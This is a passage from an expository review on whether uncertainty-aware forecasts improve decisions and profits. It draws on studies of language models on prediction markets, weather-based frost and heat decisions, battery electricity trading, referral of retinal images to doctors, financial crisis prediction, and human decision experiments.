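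The main lesson for a trader is that disagreement within an ensemble can understate epistemic uncertainty. Ten fine-tuned copies of one foundation model may agree because they inherited the same error.

### Language models on prediction markets

Prediction markets let researchers score probabilities and profits on the same events. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price q can be read as the market's probability. If a forecaster with probability p buys p − q contracts (or sells, when this is negative), the profit is (p − q)(o − q), where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A little algebra turns this into

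profit = ½ [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] + ½ (p − q)²

The first bracket is the forecaster's advantage over the market in Brier score, and the second term is never negative. A forecaster with a better Brier score than the market therefore makes money with this rule, before costs, but even one with a worse score can profit if the second term is large enough.

Suppose a contract's price is 50 cents and the true chance that it pays out is 60%. Model A forecasts 60% and model B forecasts 80%. The expected Brier scores are 0.24 for A, 0.25 for the market and 0.28 for B, so B is the worst forecaster. Both models bet on the right side of the price and earn the same expected profit per contract, but B bets three times as much, so its expected profit is 3 cents and A's is 1 cent. Brier scores and profit can therefore rank models differently even without luck, and profit depends on the betting rule as well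 as the forecasts.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models receive the same news and market prices and forecast events that have not happened yet. The 2025 evaluation covered 1,367 events and measured Brier score, calibration and average return separately, with the market price as a baseline. Many models had small calibration errors and promising returns, but they absorbed new information more slowly than the market as events drew near.

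Later results are less encouraging. *The copier line*, a forum analysis of 423,396 forecasts from the public benchmark ForecastBench, compared 527 entries with the market price each had been shown. After correction for multiple tests, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the price, and none scored significantly better. Without the correction, one AI entry and the median of a group of expert human forecasters did score significantly better.

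Real-money returns vary so much with the setting that they are of little use for ranking forecasters. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), the same language models traded on both Kalshi and Polymarket from 9 February to 9 March. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they chose their own markets from the whole exchange.

Trading results for election forecasts also depend on the setting. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scores each forecaster by the profit of an investor who trades on its probabilities. An investor who believed Polymarket's prices and traded against Kalshi would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest but lost money on the governors' races. The national contest has only one outcome, so the 73-cent profit is close to the result of a single bet. Some of the profit or loss also came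 from the exchange's fees and limits on position size.

### What a convincing test would compare

A test of whether weight uncertainty improves trading should start from one set of forecasts and change only the sizing rule. It needs four comparisons that the published studies rarely make together:

- **Equal risk.** Every strategy should run at the same volatility, or a rule that merely bets less will look safer, as the worst-case portfolios did.
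- **Volatility scaling.** The simplest rival divides each forecast by recent volatility or by a GARCH forecast. The Bayesian version has to beat this rule as well as fixed bets.
- **A plain ensemble.** Averaging helps without any posterior. In M6, the average of the teams' forecasts beat the benchmark whether it included the best 5% of teams or all of them. Averaging their portfolios did so only without the worst fifth, which nobody could have identified in advance.
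- **Costs.** Each trade should pay at least half the spread, and the researcher should report the cost at which the advantage disappears.

The test must also be long enough. If two strategies have a correlation of 0.95, a true gap of 0.2 in the Sharpe ratio takes about ten years to reach two standard errors, and a gap of 0.1 takes forty. Few researchers can wait that long. Six months of data from twenty unrelated markets would provide as much evidence as ten years from one, but truly unrelated markets are scarce, so more than twenty would be needed.

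## Evidence from weather, energy and medicine

Researchers can run far more independent tests of weather forecasts than of market forecasts, because the weather does not react to forecasts and every model covers thousands of places each day. Data on payoffs are harder to find, because few growers or wind-farm owners publish what a forecast earned them. Researchers therefore either assume plausible costs or study electricity, where prices are public.

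### Frost, heat and wind

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared two weather models by the decisions they lead to. The ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. ArchesWeatherGen is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples of tomorrow's weather, and it feeds its output back in to forecast further ahead. Neither model is a Bayesian neural network, so the comparison concerns the value of predictive distributions in general.

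Both models supplied 50 forecasts for each day of 2021, up to 15 days ahead. In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect a crop that dies at or below a threshold temperature and is safe 3°C above it. Let d be the share of the crop that would be lost without protection, falling in a straight line from 1 to 0 across those three degrees. Leaving the crop uncovered costs 10 × r × d, and protecting it costs 10 × (1 − r) × (1 − d), where r is higher for growers with more to lose. Comparing the two expected costs gives a simple rule, which is to protect when

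average d > 1 − r

Suppose the threshold is 0°C and r is 0.6. Of the 50 forecasts, 15 are at or below freezing, 10 are at 1.5°C and the rest are above 3°C. The average d is then (15 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/50 = 0.4, which leaves the grower undecided.

Arches and the physical ensemble had similar CRPS values for temperature 15 days ahead. Yet the grower's costs with Arches were up to 15% lower than with the ensemble when the threshold was low, as for hardy crops, and up to 11% higher when it was high. In the heat task, where a city decides whether to protect vulnerable people, costs with Arches were up to 9% lower ten days ahead at the highest temperatures. Arches did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

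The differences were small for wind farms, whose owners promise an amount of power and pay for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the wind task depends on the whole range of the forecast, as the CRPS does, whereas the frost task depends only on the few degrees around the threshold.

These percentages are the extremes over many combinations of threshold and cost ratio, all from a single year. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions, so they made up their own. They also checked each model against a different weather record, and they checked Arches against the reconstruction of past weather it had trained on. The results for forecasts 15 days ahead matter less to growers who can cover their plants at a day's notice.

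Their main measure, the cost gap, tests decision calibration, but it takes the absolute difference between the expected and incurred cost for each forecast before averaging. This can reward overconfidence. If frost has a 30% chance and an unprotected grower would lose 10, a 30% forecast gives an expected cost of 3. The gap is then 7 when frost comes and 3 when it doesn't, or 4.2 on average. A forecast of 0% has an average gap of only 3. The spread of Arches's forecasts was too narrow, which may have made its cost gaps misleadingly small. The incurred costs reported above do not have this fault.

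The experiment also doesn't include a user who acts on a single forecast value, so it shows that the choice between two predictive distributions can matter, but not how much a grower gains from having a distribution.

### Trading electricity with a battery

A battery owner buys electricity in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one. According to the review *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a common test strategy earns

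0.8 × selling price − buying price

per day, where the 0.8 allows for energy lost in storage. Buying at €40 and selling at €90 therefore earns €32. This profit is linear in the prices, so an owner who trades every day and does not mind risk needs only the expected price of each hour. Probabilities start to matter when the owner dislikes risk, can skip a day or attaches price limits to the orders.

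Quantile-based strategies use the forecast to set those limits. The owner offers to buy at any price up to the top of a prediction interval and to sell at any price down to the bottom. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) tested such strategies on German and Polish prices from mid-2017 to the end of 2023, with intervals from 50% to 98%. In periods of low and medium volatility, the highest profits per megawatt-hour traded came from quantile regression averaging, which combines several point forecasts into quantiles, and from its variants. This measure favours strategies that skip less profitable days.

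*Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) criticises these strategies as a test of forecasts on two grounds. One is that they do not reward honest forecasts. Suppose electricity always sells for €90, or €72 after losses, and costs €40 on nine days in ten and €60 on the tenth, so that trading is profitable every day. If the owner sets the buying limit at the 80% quantile, an honest forecaster puts it at €40, the battery is idle on the tenth day, and the average profit is €28.80. A forecaster who exaggerates the quantile to €70 earns €30 on average, because the battery trades every day and buyers in the auction pay the market price, not their limit.

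The other objection is that the strategies ignore how prices in different hours move together. If the buying and selling prices each have a standard deviation of €20 and their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the day's profit is €8.90. An owner who treated the hours as independent would calculate €25.60, even with the correct probability distribution for each hour's price.

Forecasting whole days of prices jointly avoids this. Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, forecast an ensemble of possible price paths and calculate the profit along each to get a distribution of profits. They tested the method on German and Spanish prices from 2021 to 2024 and report that it supports battery trading better than established methods, particularly when running the battery has a cost. One would expect a benefit in that case, since the owner has to decide whether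 the day is worth trading.

Forecast accuracy and trading profit are only loosely related. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) introduces a method that had the lowest root-mean-square error in nearly every year and market tested, but did not produce better economic results. On the German exchange, gains in accuracy over a benchmark did not appear to correlate with gains in profit per trade or Sharpe ratio. The link was clearer in the Iberian and New England markets, but even there only the most accurate methods improved on the benchmark's economic results. This is likely in part because a forecast that is €10 too high in every hour has a large error but still ranks the hours correctly, so a trader can use it to choose the right ones.

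Choosing a forecasting model by its performance in the trading hours seems to work better. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) compared several ways of choosing among models and found that ranking them by their quantile coverage in those hours gave the highest profit per trade on later data.

This evidence supports probabilistic forecasts more than Bayesian ones. The neural networks in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2022) significantly outperformed regressions and quantile averaging on German prices. They output the parameters of a distribution, which requires no posterior over the weights. To justify its use, a Bayesian version would have to earn more than such a network, but Schneider and colleagues found at a Belgian wind farm that differences in income between models are hard to detect.

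### Referring retinal images to a doctor

Uncertainty estimates have a more direct use in medicine, because a doctor can take over the cases where a network's prediction is uncertain. The best-known tests concern diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They apply a version of the abstention rule in which the network refers a fixed share of images, those with the most uncertain predictions, to a doctor.

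Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout on a public set of 35,126 labelled photographs. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation across repeated passes and calculated AUC on the images that the network kept. The last column comes from Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 images not used in training.

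| Share of images referred | Mild disease or worse | Moderate disease or worse | Moderate or worse, Messidor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 0.898 | 0.938 | 0.965 |
| 20% | 0.908 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| 30% | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.978 |

The network's uncertainty also tended to be higher for patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous because they had one healthy eye and one diseased eye. At one cut-off, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images but only about 8% of those the network kept, although it processed each eye separately.

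Leibig and colleagues then ranked images by the output of the same network with dropout switched off. This helped less, and for detecting mild disease it did worse than random referral until about 30% of images were referred. They concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary.

A larger benchmark by Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, suggests otherwise. They trained a bigger network in a dozen ways on the same kind of photographs, taken in the United States, and tested it on American images and on 2,929 images from India taken with different equipment. The table shows percentages before referral and after referring the 70% of images with the highest predictive entropy.

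| Method | AUC, American | Accuracy, American | AUC, Indian | Accuracy, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 87.4 → 94.9 | 88.6 → 96.5 | 92.2 → 55.4 | 86.2 → 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 → 97.4 | 90.9 → 98.1 | 94.0 → 65.3 | 86.8 → 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3 → 95.0 | 90.3 → 97.9 | 94.2 → 67.4 | 87.5 → 90.1 |
| Factorised variational inference | 83.3 → 88.2 | 85.7 → 95.9 | 91.4 → 93.0 | 84.1 → 92.7 |

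On American images, referral raised the ordinary network's AUC by 7.5 points and the dropout network's by 6.0, so an ordinary network can identify its own doubtful cases. The dropout network still had the higher AUC after referral because it started with a higher one.

On the Indian images, the AUC on the retained images fell for most methods as the network referred more cases to doctors. For the ordinary network, it fell to little better than chance. This can happen when a network is confident that some diseased eyes are healthy, a dangerous mistake because no doctor reviews those images. Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones, so a hospital that checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

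Band and colleagues say that using uncertainty to refer patients hurt performance on the Indian images. This is true of the AUC, but accuracy on the retained images rose for every method except the ordinary network, whose small fall was within the noise. The accuracy gains were mostly far smaller than on American images. Factorised variational inference was the weakest of the four methods on American images but the best on Indian ones after referral. This is some evidence that weight uncertainty helps when data shift, but a hospital choosing a method on American data would not have picked factorised variational inference.

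A second test looks more favourable to dropout, but every test image showed disease, so a network that called every eye diseased would have scored 100% without referring any images. Networks trained on images with at most moderate disease had to classify severe cases. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the images, whereas the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. The other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network.

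Both studies used an earlier generation of networks and tested them on labelled photographs, without following patients. Their figures cover only the images that the network did not refer to a doctor. A clinic also needs to know how often its doctors are right about the difficult images referred to them, and how much their time costs. At a 70% referral rate, the network does less than a third of the work.

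### Predicting financial crises

Financial crises are rare, so the weights of a model that predicts them should be very uncertain. *Uncertainty in financial crisis prediction* (Page, 2022), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, applied a Bayesian neural network to yearly data on 18 advanced economies from 1870 to 2017. An earlier version of the database, with 17 countries, had 92 crisis observations and 2,407 others. The count of 92 overstates the evidence, because crises such as that of 2008 affect many countries at once.

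Page held back the 2006 data for the United Kingdom and used them to make a forecast with 200 draws of the network's weights. The average probability of a crisis in 2007 or 2008 was 0.83, with a fairly narrow 95% interval. Page concludes that the network was correct and that its confidence was justified.

One case cannot establish either. A network that gave a probability of 0.83 to every country in every year would have passed the same test. Page also trained the network on the full period except for that observation, so the training data included 2006 figures for other countries heading into the same crisis and figures for Britain from later years. A central bank in 2006 did not have these data.

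A fair test would train only on data from before each forecast, score many forecasts, including those for quiet years, and compare the Bayesian neural network with other models. *Wir sind die Roboter* (2020), an earlier Bank Underground post, compared random forests, ordinary neural networks and other machine-learning models on this task. Page describes the Bayesian neural network's accuracy as competitive but gives no figures.

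It is also unclear how a policymaker would use the interval. It would not affect a one-off choice, such as whether to make banks hold more capital next year, because that choice depends only on the average probability. The interval could help with other choices, such as whether to wait for more information.

### Do people decide better with probabilities?

All the tests so far assume that the user picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested whether people do this in road-salting experiments published in 2012. LeClerc (2014) describes them in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the first experiment, 304 students each managed the roads of an imaginary town for 120 winter days. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000. Salting therefore has the lower expected cost when the chance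 of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%.

Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group also saw the probability of freezing, and another saw the same figure as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A third received advice from a computer, which recommended salting exactly when the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The last group saw only the temperature. The forecasts had an average error of 3.3°F on half of the days and twice that on the other half.

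The table gives the average expected loss per day, in dollars, beyond that of the best rule. It covers the 284 students whose answers LeClerc kept, split by which kind of forecast came first. The last row is the loss from salting every day, calculated from LeClerc's figures.

| Information | Accurate forecasts first | Poor forecasts first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 223 | 309 |
| Frequency | 205 | 283 |
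| Computer's advice | 293 | 276 |
| Temperature only | 330 | 316 |
| None (salt every day) | 38 | 38 |

When accurate forecasts came first, showing probabilities reduced the avoidable loss by about a third, and showing frequencies reduced it slightly more. The students' expected spending, including the unavoidable cost, fell by 8–10%. They also trusted these forecasts more, rating them 2.6 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.1 for the temperature alone. When poor forecasts came first, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The early poor forecasts seem to have removed the benefit of showing uncertainty, even after the forecasts improved.

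Every group did much worse than it would have by ignoring the forecasts and salting every day. The payment scheme may explain part of this. Students received a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount daily salting would have left them. Salting every day therefore earned them nothing, and ending with far less also earned them nothing, so students who wanted cash had a reason to gamble.

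Most students also did not know the right threshold. Of the 226 in the groups without advice, only two described anything like comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Among students who reported a cut-off for salting, the average was about 31% for those given probabilities and 27 days in 100 for those given frequencies. A perfectly calibrated forecast would not have corrected that. Following the computer's advice would have, but students often disregarded it, and those who received it did not do significantly better than those given only the temperature.

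Professionals may behave differently. Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, describe a game for people in the wind-power industry. Players chose whether to sell all or half of an offshore wind farm's output when the wind might be strong enough to shut the turbines down. Selling everything earned 5,000 if the turbines kept running and lost 5,000 if they stopped. Selling half earned 2,500 or nothing. If p is the chance of a shutdown, the expected incomes are

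5,000 − 10,000p for selling everything, and 2,500 − 2,500p for selling half

so selling half is better when p is above one third. Players first decided on the basis of three single forecasts and could then change their minds after seeing a probabilistic one.

Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues (2021) reported in a webinar on the game that the 120 players changed their decisions in 18% of cases, and that 91% of them did so at least once. Slides from ESIG, an industry group for energy systems, describe the benefit as "slightly higher income", with more correct decisions and fewer risky ones. The gain is hard to attribute to the probabilities because every player saw them second. The game's designers also warn that people tend to stick to a decision they have already made, which could hide part of the benefit.

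They therefore changed the design. In the second game, each player makes 20 decisions with single forecasts and 20 with probabilistic ones, in random order, and states their confidence each time. Preliminary results from 50 players were in the same direction as those from the first game.

In the first game, players once saw narrow uncertainty bands, expected no shutdown and took a risk that went wrong. An overconfident network would produce narrow bands more often, and its users would have no way to tell them from the bands on a truly safe day.
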